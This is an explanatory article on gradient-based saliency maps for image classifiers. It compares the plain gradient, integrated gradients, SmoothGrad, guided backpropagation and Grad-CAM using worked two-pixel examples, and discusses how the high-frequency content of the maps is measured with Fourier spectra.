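# High-frequency structure in gradient saliency maps and how far the maps can be trusted

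## What is a gradient saliency map, and how is it computed?

A gradient saliency map is an image, the same height and width as a photograph, that marks how strongly each pixel of the photograph affects one output of a neural network. It is computed by taking a derivative for every pixel, which is the rate at which the network's score for a class (such as "gazelle") rises or falls as that pixel gets slightly brighter. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman brought the technique to large image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). Scientists still use it, and *Interpreting Cosmological Information from Neural Networks in the Hydrodynamic Universe* (2025) applies it to networks that estimate cosmological parameters from images. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues call saliency maps a cornerstone of visual explanation in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), and add that the field has no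 consensus on what the maps are for.

Critics raise two separate complaints about saliency maps. The first is that much of a typical gradient map is fine variation from one pixel to the next, so it looks like television static. The second is that some methods that give much cleaner pictures produce nearly the same picture after someone replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. Gradient maps do change in this test, so how clean a map looks is not a reliable guide to how closely it depends on the network.

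### Classifiers and class scores

An image classifier takes in an image as an array of numbers and returns a score for each class. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is an array of 150,528 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A network trained on the thousand categories of the ImageNet challenge returns a thousand scores, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The scores, also called logits, can be positive or negative. A final step, the softmax, converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people treat as probabilities.

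The classic image networks consist largely of three operations, repeated in layers. Convolution slides a small grid of weights over the array; at each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the results. The weights are the same at every position, so a pattern gets the same response wherever it appears. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged (ReLU(u) = max(0, u)). Birchfield (2026) shows in *Introduction to Computer Vision* that without a step like this, two layers of weights multiply out into a single layer, so any number of layers can compute only a weighted sum. Max-pooling shrinks the array by keeping only the largest number in each small window.

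Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the error on labelled images. Finding that direction requires the derivative of the error with respect to every weight, which backpropagation computes by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the output back to the input. Computing a saliency map uses the same procedure, but holds the weights fixed and takes the derivative of a class score with respect to each input pixel.

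### The plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues begin with a case where the answer is obvious. If the class score were a weighted sum of the pixels, S(x) = w·x + b, then the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum over the whole range of possible images. Close to one particular image x₀, though, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by one:

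S(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w = dS/dx at x₀.

The vector w is the plain gradient, which many papers call the "vanilla gradient". It holds one number for each colour value of each pixel and applies only to that image and that class.

Each kind of layer has its own rule for the backward pass. A convolution passes derivatives back by convolving them with the same grid of weights, flipped. A ReLU passes a derivative back unchanged if its input was positive in the forward pass, and otherwise passes back zero. Max-pooling sends the whole derivative to the position that held the maximum and zero to the other positions in the window. The image therefore determines which ReLUs and pooling positions pass derivatives back.

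A network with two pixels, a and b, is small enough to do by hand. Let its class score be

S = 3·ReLU(2a − b) − ReLU(a + b − 4),

and let the image be (a, b) = (3, 2). Going forward, the first ReLU receives 4 and the second receives 1. Both are positive, so S = 3·4 − 1 = 11. Going backward, the derivative of S is 3 at the output of the first ReLU and −1 at the output of the second, and both switches are open. Pixel a enters the first ReLU with weight 2 and the second with weight 1, which gives 3·2 − 1·1 = 5. Pixel b enters with weights −1 and 1, which gives 3·(−1) − 1·1 = −4. The gradient is (5, −4).

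Raising a by 0.1 should then raise the score by 0.5, and it does, to 11.5. Near this image the score is exactly 5a − 4b + 4. Further away a switch flips and the formula no longer holds:

| Image (a, b) | Inputs to the two ReLUs | Score S | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 4 and 1 | 11 | (5, −4) |
| (3, 0.5) | 5.5 and −0.5 | 16.5 | (6, −3) |
| (0, 2) | −2 and −2 | 0 | (0, 0) |

At (0, 2) both switches are shut and the gradient is zero, even though increasing a from 0 to 3 would raise the score from 0 to 11. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that assign credit to inputs, lists this as a standing weakness of the plain gradient, because a feature that matters a lot to the prediction can still get a value near zero wherever the score is locally flat.

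### From the gradient to a picture

The 2013 method computes a map for one class, usually the one with the highest score. It runs the image forward through the network, then runs one backward pass from that class score to the pixels, which gives each pixel a gradient value for each of its three colour channels. It takes the absolute values and keeps the largest of the three at each pixel. The results are shown as a greyscale image of the same size as the original, with larger values brighter.

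Taking absolute values discards the direction of each pixel's effect. In the two-pixel example, the map shows 5 and 4, so a viewer can't tell that brightening b lowers the score. Many later papers keep the sign. The maps that Simonyan and colleagues published are also probably smoother than what one backward pass gives, because they averaged ten maps for each photograph, computed on ten cropped and mirrored versions of it. Their network is now outdated. It had five convolutional layers and was trained on 1.2 million ImageNet images, and its top five guesses all missed the right label on 17.7% of the validation images.

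Using a derivative to explain a single decision is an older idea. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined an "explanation vector" as the gradient of a class probability at a given data point. The sign of each entry gives the direction of the effect, and its absolute value gives the strength. One of their tests used 16 by 16 pixel images of handwritten twos and eights. The classifier, a support vector machine, did not output probabilities, so they fitted a smoother model to imitate its labels and differentiated that model instead. For several of the twos, the vector marked the missing strokes that would turn the two into an eight. *Principal Sensitivity Analysis* (2014) traces the idea further back, to Zurada's method for deleting unimportant inputs from a network and to the "sensitivity maps" that Kjems and colleagues drew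 for brain imaging.

### Why the score before the softmax

Baehrens and colleagues differentiated a probability, but most later work has followed Simonyan and colleagues in differentiating the class score. Simonyan and colleagues gave their reason for using the score in a companion experiment, in which they generated an image to maximise a class. They noted that a probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, even if the chosen class's own score stays the same.

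There is a numerical reason as well. Write p for the softmax probability of the chosen class. The derivative formula in Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, rearranges to

dp/dx = p · (the class's own gradient − the average gradient of all classes, weighted by their probabilities).

When the network assigns the class a probability p close to 1, the weighted average nearly equals the class's own gradient, so the difference between them is close to zero. If the two-pixel network has one rival class with a constant score of 0, the probability at (3, 2) is 0.99998 and its gradient is roughly (0.00008, −0.00007), about 60,000 times smaller than the score's gradient of (5, −4).

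Using the gradients of class scores rather than probabilities has a drawback, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) explain in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the same function of the image to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged for every image, because the softmax cancels it, but it can change the gradients of the scores by any amount. In the toy case, adding −5a + 4b to both scores leaves every prediction intact but changes the gradient at (3, 2) from (5, −4) to (0, 0), which makes the map for that input blank.

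This is a serious objection to treating the map as a fact about the network's decisions. It is less damaging in practice, because ordinary training is not designed to add such a term, and Srinivas and Fleuret themselves ask why the gradients of normally trained networks are as structured as they are. Lerma and Lucas generally favour using probabilities, except for methods prone to vanishing gradients, and the plain gradient is clearly one of those. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the choice between probabilities and pre-softmax scores as still under debate, with most methods using the pre-softmax score.

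### Sensitivity and "looking"

A gradient map shows which tiny changes to the image would change the class score, and by how much. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) uses a car detector to distinguish this from explaining the score itself. The gradient addresses "what makes this image more/less a car?" rather than "what makes this image a car?" The arithmetic reflects this distinction, because the paper squares the gradient entries to get a relevance for each pixel, and those relevances add up to the squared length of the gradient rather than to the score. For the two-pixel network, the sum is 25 + 16 = 41, which has no particular relation to the score of 11.

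*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) uses a photograph to show that changing a pixel can affect the score even if the pixel isn't evidence for the label. A network correctly labels the picture, in which yellow flowers hide part of the bird, "rooster". The gradient marks pixels on the flowers, which are not evidence for a rooster, because changing them in the right way would uncover more of the bird and raise the score. The missing strokes in the handwritten twos are another example of this.

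A high-gradient pixel is one where a small change would most change the prediction, but readers often take the map as a record of what the network looked at. Birchfield, in a textbook from this year, gives the correct definition and then describes such a pixel as one the network is "looking at". *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) describes the maps of a small digit classifier as its learned "attentional strategy" because they highlight the stem and cross-bar of a 4. The metaphor comes from human vision, but the eye skips most of a scene, while a convolutional network runs the same arithmetic over the whole image.

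Gradient saliency maps carry real information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues expected high-gradient pixels to fall on the object, and they tested this by turning maps into bounding boxes for the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but unlike the winner they had trained only on image labels, without object locations. The boxes also depended partly on a colour-segmentation step, which they added because a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object. *SmoothGrad* (2017) describes the match between raw gradients and the regions a person would pick as "rough at best". These results don't establish whether the maps are faithful, meaning how well they reflect what the network's output depends on. For example, a map could highlight a gazelle even though the network relied on the grass around it.

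### Spatial frequency and edges

*SmoothGrad* also calls raw gradient maps visually noisy. Describing that noise more precisely requires some vocabulary from image processing, which applies to saliency maps as well as photographs because both are grids of numbers.

Spatial frequency is how rapidly values vary from pixel to pixel. A smooth ramp from black on the left to white on the right has a low frequency because neighbouring pixels are almost equal. A checkerboard with squares one pixel wide has the highest frequency possible on the grid because every pixel differs from the ones beside it. A single sharp edge between a black area and a white area has both low frequencies, from the two flat areas, and high frequencies, from the abrupt jump.

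The Fourier transform makes this precise by rewriting an image as a sum of wavy stripe patterns, each with its own frequency, direction and amount. Squaring those amounts gives the power spectrum. Birchfield works through several cases. Stripes that repeat 12 times across an image produce one pair of peaks, 12 steps either side of the centre of the spectrum. A sharp edge contains stripes of every frequency, in the direction that crosses the edge. Alternating black and white bands, for instance, are a sum of waves at 1, 3, 5, 7 times the basic frequency and so on, with power falling as 1, 1/9, 1/25, 1/49. A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies and removes the high ones, which blurs the image. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels is a crude low-pass filter that turns the one-pixel checkerboard uniform grey but barely changes the ramp.

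An edge detector is an image filter that marks sharp changes of brightness. It uses no trained model, so its output depends only on the image. The common Sobel filter subtracts the pixels to the left of a point from those to the right, counting the middle row double, does the same vertically, and combines the two results into one edge strength. Its response is 8 on a ramp that climbs from 0 to 255 in steps of 1 per pixel, and 1,020 on a direct jump from 0 to 255. Textbooks also call this quantity a gradient, but it measures how brightness changes with position in the image, whereas the gradient in a saliency map measures how a class score changes with a pixel's brightness.

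"High-frequency" and "edge-like" mean different things. A one-pixel checkerboard has the highest frequency the grid allows, but the Sobel filter returns exactly zero on it because the filter compares pixels two apart, which are always the same colour.

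## How do the methods built on the gradient differ?

Several methods build on the plain gradient and aim for cleaner or more complete maps. Some multiply the gradient by the image, some average it over many versions of the image, and some change the rule that a ReLU follows in the backward pass. Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a late layer instead of continuing to the pixels. The two-pixel network introduced above can illustrate most of these changes. Its score is S = 3·ReLU(2a − b) − ReLU(a + b − 4). At the image (3, 2), the score is 11 and the plain gradient is (5, −4).

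### Gradient × input

Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value:

gradient × input for pixel i = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the input turns a measure of sensitivity into a measure of contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difference with an investment example in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose someone's capital in ten years will be 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000.

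In the two-pixel network, gradient × input gives (3·5, 2·(−4)) = (15, −8). These values add up to 7, but the score is 11. The missing 4 is the constant term in the local formula 5a − 4b + 4, and it comes from the constant, or bias, inside the second ReLU. Without that bias, the score at (3, 2) would be 7, matching the sum. In any ReLU network without biases, gradient × input adds up to the score, because near any image the score is a weighted sum of the pixels with no constant added. Sarpong and Commey list this property as holding only for linear models, which is too strict.

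The main weakness of multiplying the gradient by the image is that the map then partly reflects the image rather than the network. A pixel with value 0 is always 0 in the map, so, as *SmoothGrad* points out, the map for a black ball on a white background can't highlight the ball if black is encoded as 0. A sharp edge in the photograph can also create an edge in the map where the gradient has none, so it is hard to know how much of the map's sharpness comes from the network.

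### Saturation, completeness and integrated gradients

Saturation occurs when the score levels off, leaving an important pixel with a gradient of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises with x from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes gradient × input as a way to address saturation, but in this example it still gives 2 · 0 = 0.

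Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, looks beyond the image itself. It needs a baseline x′, an image that stands for the absence of any features, which is usually all black. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image, then multiplies by how far each pixel has moved:

integrated gradient for pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

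For the levelled-off function with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in input, 2, gives 1, the full change in output.

In the two-pixel network, the line from (0, 0) to (3, 2) passes through the points (3α, 2α). The first ReLU receives 4α, so it is on along the whole line. The second receives 5α − 4, so it switches on only after α = 0.8. The gradient is (6, −3) for the first 80% of the line and (5, −4) for the last 20%, which averages to (5.8, −3.2). Multiplying by the pixel values gives (17.4, −6.4), which sum to 11.

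That match occurs because integrated gradients always satisfies completeness, which means that the values for all the pixels add up to S(x) − S(x′), the difference in score between the image and the baseline. At each point on the line, multiplying each pixel's gradient by the rate at which that pixel's value changes, then summing over all the pixels, gives the rate at which the score changes. Adding up these changes along the line gives the total change in score. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of the values. For example, a value of 17.4 represents 17.4 points of class score.

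Completeness also works as a check on the computation. Software approximates the integral with a sum over steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the value completeness requires. They advise users to compare the total with that value and add steps if the two disagree. With a black baseline and a single step, taken at the image itself, the method is the same as gradient × input.

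The integrated gradients formula printed by Adebayo and colleagues fails the same check because its integral contains an extra α. For a linear model S = w·x + b, the gradient is w everywhere on the line, so the integrated gradient for each pixel should be (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·wᵢ. Their formula gives half of this, so the values add up to only half the change in score, which violates completeness. The error doesn't affect their argument, since halving every value leaves the picture unchanged once it is rescaled for display.

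Completeness fixes the total but not how to divide it between pixels. Suppose the path from (0, 0) to (3, 2) changes a first and then b. The score rises from 0 to 18 and then falls to 11, so a gets 18 and b gets −7. If b changes first, the score stays at 0 until a changes, so b gets 0 and a gets 11. Both divisions sum to 11, as completeness requires, and so does (17.4, −6.4). Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two inputs that play identical roles and have equal values.

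The main weakness of integrated gradients is that its result depends on the baseline. At the image (0, 2), where the score is 0, a black baseline gives (0, 0). A baseline of (3, 2) gives (−11, 0), because the score drops by 11 from the baseline to the image and only a changes. With a black baseline, black pixels always get zero, as they do with gradient × input. Sarpong and Commey add that the early part of the line can run through images unlike anything in the training data, where training has not constrained the network's gradients.

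### When ε-LRP and DeepLIFT reduce to gradient × input

Two other methods also try to divide up the score, but layer by layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and shares it out among the inputs of each layer in proportion to their contributions. A common version, ε-LRP, adds a small number ε to the denominators to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. DeepLIFT runs both the image and a baseline image through the network and shares out the differences between the two runs.

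Ancona and colleagues showed that both methods amount to ordinary backpropagation with a different slope at each ReLU. Write z for the ReLU's input on the actual image and z′ for its input on the baseline:

- ε-LRP uses the slope ReLU(z)/z, then multiplies the result by the input.
- DeepLIFT, in its standard "Rescale" form, uses (ReLU(z) − ReLU(z′))/(z − z′), then multiplies by the input minus the baseline.

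ReLU(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, the same as the ordinary slope of ReLU. So ε-LRP reduces to gradient × input whenever all the network's nonlinear steps are ReLUs and ε is small enough to ignore. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) derives the same result in a different way. Whether the match holds in a network with biases depends on the exact rule. Sarpong and Commey say it fails, but in the version that Ancona and colleagues analyse, each bias receives its own share of the score. For the two-pixel network, this version gives (15, −8), the same as gradient × input, and assigns the remaining 4 to the bias.

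DeepLIFT needs stricter conditions to reduce to gradient × input. In a ReLU network it does so if the baseline is zero and there are no biases, because every z′ is then zero. The second ReLU in the two-pixel network has a bias, so its z′ is −4 and its DeepLIFT slope is (1 − 0)/(1 + 4) = 0.2 instead of 1. The result is (17.4, −6.4), the same as integrated gradients. The two methods always agree in a network with a single layer of ReLUs. In deeper networks DeepLIFT approximates integrated gradients with far fewer passes, and Ancona and colleagues found a very high correlation between them except in networks that multiply features together.

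A drawback of DeepLIFT is that its values can depend on how someone has wired up the network, even when the wiring makes no difference to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of networks that shows this:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Networks f and g give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f but (2, −1) for g. Sarpong and Commey's comparison table lists DeepLIFT's Rescale form as independent of wiring, but f and g are a counterexample.

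### SmoothGrad, VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad takes a different approach to the static in plain gradient maps. It makes n copies of the image, adds random noise to each, computes the gradient for every copy, and averages the results:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇S(x + εₖ), where each εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the image with random noise added. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" conjectures that the gradient fluctuates sharply over changes in the image too small for a person to see, so a local average would be more meaningful than the value at one point. In tests on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, the maps that looked best came from noise with a standard deviation between 10% and 20% of the image's brightness range. Using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

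SmoothGrad estimates the plain gradient map of a smoother surrogate network, one with weaker high input-space frequencies than the original. The surrogate's score at x is the average of S(x + ε) over all possible noise ε. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so the surrogate's gradient is the average of ∇S(x + ε). Sarpong and Commey note that this is the quantity SmoothGrad estimates.

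This identity holds only if the gradients keep their signs when averaged. The 2017 formula keeps them, and its inventors treat absolute values as a display choice. But Sarpong and Commey write SmoothGrad with the absolute value inside the average, and note that this version is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

The V-shaped score S(x) = |x| shows why. Its gradient is −1 on the left and +1 on the right. At the bottom of the V, the noise lands equally often on each side, so the signed gradients average to 0, which is the slope of a smoothed V at that point. The absolute values average to 1 there and everywhere else. A function with a slope of 1 everywhere is a straight line, which smoothing a V cannot produce.

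SmoothGrad's main weakness, which follows from the identity, is that its map describes the surrogate rather than the real network. The user's choice of σ determines how much the two differ. Noise can also push pixels outside the range of valid brightness values, so some gradients come from inputs that could not be images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) calls this effect "inherent noise" and reports a proportion as high as 12.62%.

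VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad use the same noisy copies but summarise the gradients differently. For each pixel,

VarGrad = the variance of ∂S/∂xᵢ over the noisy copies

squared SmoothGrad = the average of (∂S/∂xᵢ)² over the noisy copies

The average of a square equals the variance plus the square of the average, so squared SmoothGrad is VarGrad plus the square of signed SmoothGrad. The V-shaped score separates the three:

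| Position on the V | SmoothGrad | VarGrad | Squared SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the bottom | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Far up the right side | 1 | 0 | 1 |

VarGrad highlights pixels whose gradient is unstable. It gives zero to every pixel of a linear model, however large the weights, so it is a poor measure of importance on its own. Squared SmoothGrad emphasizes large gradients, but it can't distinguish a pixel with a steady effect from one whose effect switches between positive and negative. Both methods discard the sign of the effect.

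### Deconvnet and guided backpropagation

The deconvnet began as a way to study units inside a network rather than to explain class scores. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used it to see which patterns in an image excite a particular unit. They kept that unit's activation, set the others in its layer to zero, and ran the network in reverse, replacing negative values with zero at each ReLU. In one case, photographs that seemed to have little in common all excited the same feature in the fifth layer, and the deconvnet showed that the feature was responding to grass in the background.

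If the reverse pass starts from a class score, the deconvnet is the same as backpropagation except for its rule at the ReLUs. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, found that it failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of a network without max-pooling. They proposed guided backpropagation, which combines the deconvnet's rule with the ordinary one. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, set the three rules side by side. If z is the ReLU's input in the forward pass and R is the signal that reaches it in the backward pass, they are:

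| Method | The ReLU passes R back only if |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | z > 0 |
| Deconvnet | R > 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and R > 0 |

Guided backpropagation gives sharper pictures than the other two methods, but Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that neither it nor the deconvnet computes a true gradient. In the two-pixel network at (3, 2), both ReLUs are on and receive backward signals of 3 and −1. Guided backpropagation blocks the −1, so the map leaves out the second ReLU's contribution and is 3·(2, −1) = (6, −3).

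If the second ReLU's output weight changes from −1 to −5, the score becomes S = 3·ReLU(2a − b) − 5·ReLU(a + b − 4), and its value at (3, 2) falls from 11 to 7.

| Method | Output weight −1 (S = 11) | Output weight −5 (S = 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (5, −4) | (1, −8) |
| Gradient × input | (15, −8) | (3, −16) |
| Integrated gradients from zero | (17.4, −6.4) | (15, −8) |
| Deconvnet | (6, −3) | (6, −3) |
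| Guided backpropagation | (6, −3) | (6, −3) |

The plain gradient for a drops from 5 to 1, while the guided backpropagation map stays the same, as it would for any negative weight. With a weight of −7, the gradient for a would be −1, so brightening a would lower the score, but guided backpropagation would still give it a value of 6. Blocking negative signals is also part of the reason the method tends to redraw the image.

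The deconvnet loses even more information, because it ignores whether a ReLU was on in the forward pass. At (0, 2) both ReLUs are off, so the plain gradient and guided backpropagation give (0, 0), but the deconvnet still gives (6, −3).

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that neither method can identify negative influences on the output. This is slightly too strong, since b keeps its value of −3 in the example because there is no ReLU between the first layer's weights and the pixels. But both methods set a negative influence to zero when it has to pass back through a ReLU. In the network f above, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 when x₁ = 3 lowers the output from 2 to 1, yet both methods give x₂ a value of zero.

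### Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

A map for one class should look different from a map for another. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used a photograph of a cat and a dog to show that guided backpropagation falls short here, since its maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" were nearly identical. Their own method, Grad-CAM, works with the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer outputs a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, A¹, A² and so on, each of which records where in the image one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight and adds them up:

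αₖ = the average of ∂S/∂Aᵏ over all positions in the grid

Grad-CAM = ReLU(α₁A¹ + α₂A² + …)

The final ReLU in Grad-CAM keeps only the regions that count in favour of the class. Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes around the regions highlighted for VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. For the network's top guess, the localisation error was 56.51% with Grad-CAM and 61.12% with the plain gradient.

Grad-CAM maps have low resolution. The grid for VGG-16 is 14 by 14, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. The maps look smooth because this small grid is enlarged to the size of the image. Averaging the gradients over each feature map also loses information. If a feature map has a gradient of +1 in one cell, −1 in another, and zero elsewhere, its weight is zero and it drops out of the result, although both cells affect the score. A later variant, HiResCAM, avoids this by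 multiplying each cell by its own gradient.

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to recover the fine detail, so they enlarged the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplied it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map:

Guided Grad-CAM = enlarged Grad-CAM × guided backpropagation

For the class "tiger cat", Guided Grad-CAM shows the cat's stripes and pointed ears and leaves out the dog. Grad-CAM selects the region, but all the detail inside it comes from guided backpropagation, so the map also misses the effects of negative weights.

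## How much of a saliency map is high-frequency structure, and how is it measured?

Plain gradient maps look grainy, while Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs. Researchers measure this difference by taking the Fourier transform of the maps. On ImageNet classifiers, gradient methods produce maps with the most power at high spatial frequencies, followed by Grad-CAM. Maps from methods that hide parts of the image and record how the classifier's score changes have the least.

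### Two meanings of "high frequency"

Papers on saliency maps use "frequency" in two senses. Spatial frequency is the pixel-to-pixel variation in a picture, described earlier. Input-space frequency is a property of the network's scoring function. It is how rapidly the class score varies as pixel values change, and it would show up on a graph of the score against the brightness of one pixel.

By definition, neither implies the other. Suppose a classifier of eight-pixel images has the score

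S = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ + x₅ − x₆ + x₇ − x₈.

A graph of this score against any pixel is a straight line, so nothing varies rapidly in input space. But the gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1), which has the highest spatial frequency that a row of pixels allows. Now take the score

S = sin(100·(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₈)).

This score goes through almost 16 complete waves as one pixel's brightness rises from 0 to 1. But every pixel has the same gradient, 100·cos(100·(x₁ + … + x₈)), so the map is a uniform grey.

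This distinction affects which method will clean up a map. SmoothGrad weakens high input-space frequencies, but the alternating classifier's gradient is the same at every noisy copy of the image, so SmoothGrad leaves its map unchanged. Blurring that map would cancel most of the alternation. For the sine classifier, blurring the map changes nothing, while SmoothGrad shrinks the gradient to almost zero.

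*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) uses the spatial meaning. So do two attribution methods, *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), although they analyse the frequencies of input images rather than of finished maps. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) use the input-space meaning in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* and warn readers not to confuse it with the spatial one. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) uses both. The grid-like patterns it is meant to remove from maps are spatial, but its "low-pass filtering" step averages over small random changes to the image, as SmoothGrad does, so it filters input-space frequencies.

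Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measure spatial frequency and treat it as evidence about input-space frequency. They argue that if neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as in photographs, the spatial and input-space spectra fall off in matching ways at high frequencies. This assumes that a network trained on such images learns features that are also smooth across the image. They concede in the appendix that this assumption has no formal proof and rules out sharp changes such as edges. The alternating classifier above violates it. In *Toward a Principled Theory of XAI via Spectral Analysis*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour blur the distinction between the two kinds of frequency when they restate the theorem. They give the network's scoring function a "spatial power spectrum", which it can't have because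 it has no width or height.

### Two maps of eight pixels

A one-dimensional example shows what a spatial spectrum records. These two maps contain the same eight values in a different order:

- smooth: 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1
- alternating: 1, 4, 2, 3, 2, 3, 1, 4

The Fourier transform rewrites each map as its average value, 2.5, plus waves that repeat one, two, three or four times across the row. Each repeat needs at least two pixels, so a row of eight pixels allows at most four. The amplitude of the fastest wave is the absolute value of the sum of the pixels taken with alternating signs. The smooth map gives 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + 4 − 3 + 2 − 1 = 0. The alternating map gives 1 − 4 + 2 − 3 + 2 − 3 + 1 − 4 = −8, so its amplitude is 8. For the slower waves, cosines and sines replace the plus and minus signs.

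| Waves across the map | Smooth: amplitude | Smooth: share of power | Alternating: amplitude | Alternating: share of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.31 | 99.5% | 1.08 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.5% | 2.61 | 17.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 8.00 | 80.0% |

The squared amplitudes for one, two and three waves count twice in the shares of power, because the transform lists every wave except the fastest as a mirror-image pair.

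Two simple methods reduce each spectrum to one number. The first fits a straight line to the four amplitudes and takes its slope, which is −1.85 for the smooth map and +2.34 for the alternating map. The second averages the frequencies, weighting each by its share of the power, which gives 1.01 for the smooth map and 3.74 for the alternating map. The two main published measures are versions of these methods.

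### The Fourier signature and its slope

Muzellec and colleagues measure high-frequency content by the slope of a line fitted to the Fourier amplitudes of the maps. They take the two-dimensional Fourier transform of each map and record the amplitude of every component. Components with the same frequency but different directions form a ring around the centre of the spectrum, and averaging the amplitudes around each ring gives one number per frequency. They average these numbers over 1,000 images to get the "Fourier signature" of a method, then fit a straight line to it. They call the slope of this line the "power/frequency slope", although it is calculated from amplitudes and power is squared amplitude. A steep negative slope means the maps have little high-frequency content, and a slope near zero means they have a lot.

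The usual unit for the horizontal axis is cycles per image. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) gives 112 as the highest frequency a 224 by 224 image can hold, because each cycle needs at least two pixels. Muzellec and colleagues describe filters with cut-offs of up to 224 in the same unit. These cut-offs probably refer to the full width of the band the filter keeps, which for 224 runs from −112 to 112, rather than to a frequency.

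Their main results come from ResNet50V2, a convolutional ImageNet classifier from 2016. The gradient methods, which include the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, had the most high-frequency power. The methods with the least were those that only perturb the image and observe the output. One of these is RISE, which hides many random sets of regions and credits the regions that were visible when the class probability stayed high. Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ fell in between. (One sentence in the paper gives gradient methods a "lower" slope than the perturbation methods, which fits the paper's own definition only if "lower" means less steep.)

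Muzellec and colleagues describe their results on two newer networks as consistent with this. One is ConvNeXt (2022), a convolutional network. The other is ViT (2020), a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and combines information across them with an operation called attention. Muzellec and colleagues also describe the ViT's gradients as smoother. They left Grad-CAM out of the ViT tests because, they say, it needs convolutions, so their tests don't show whether Grad-CAM keeps its middle position on the ViT. Other researchers do run Grad-CAM on vision transformers by arranging the patches' internal values in a grid and treating them as feature maps, as *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) does.

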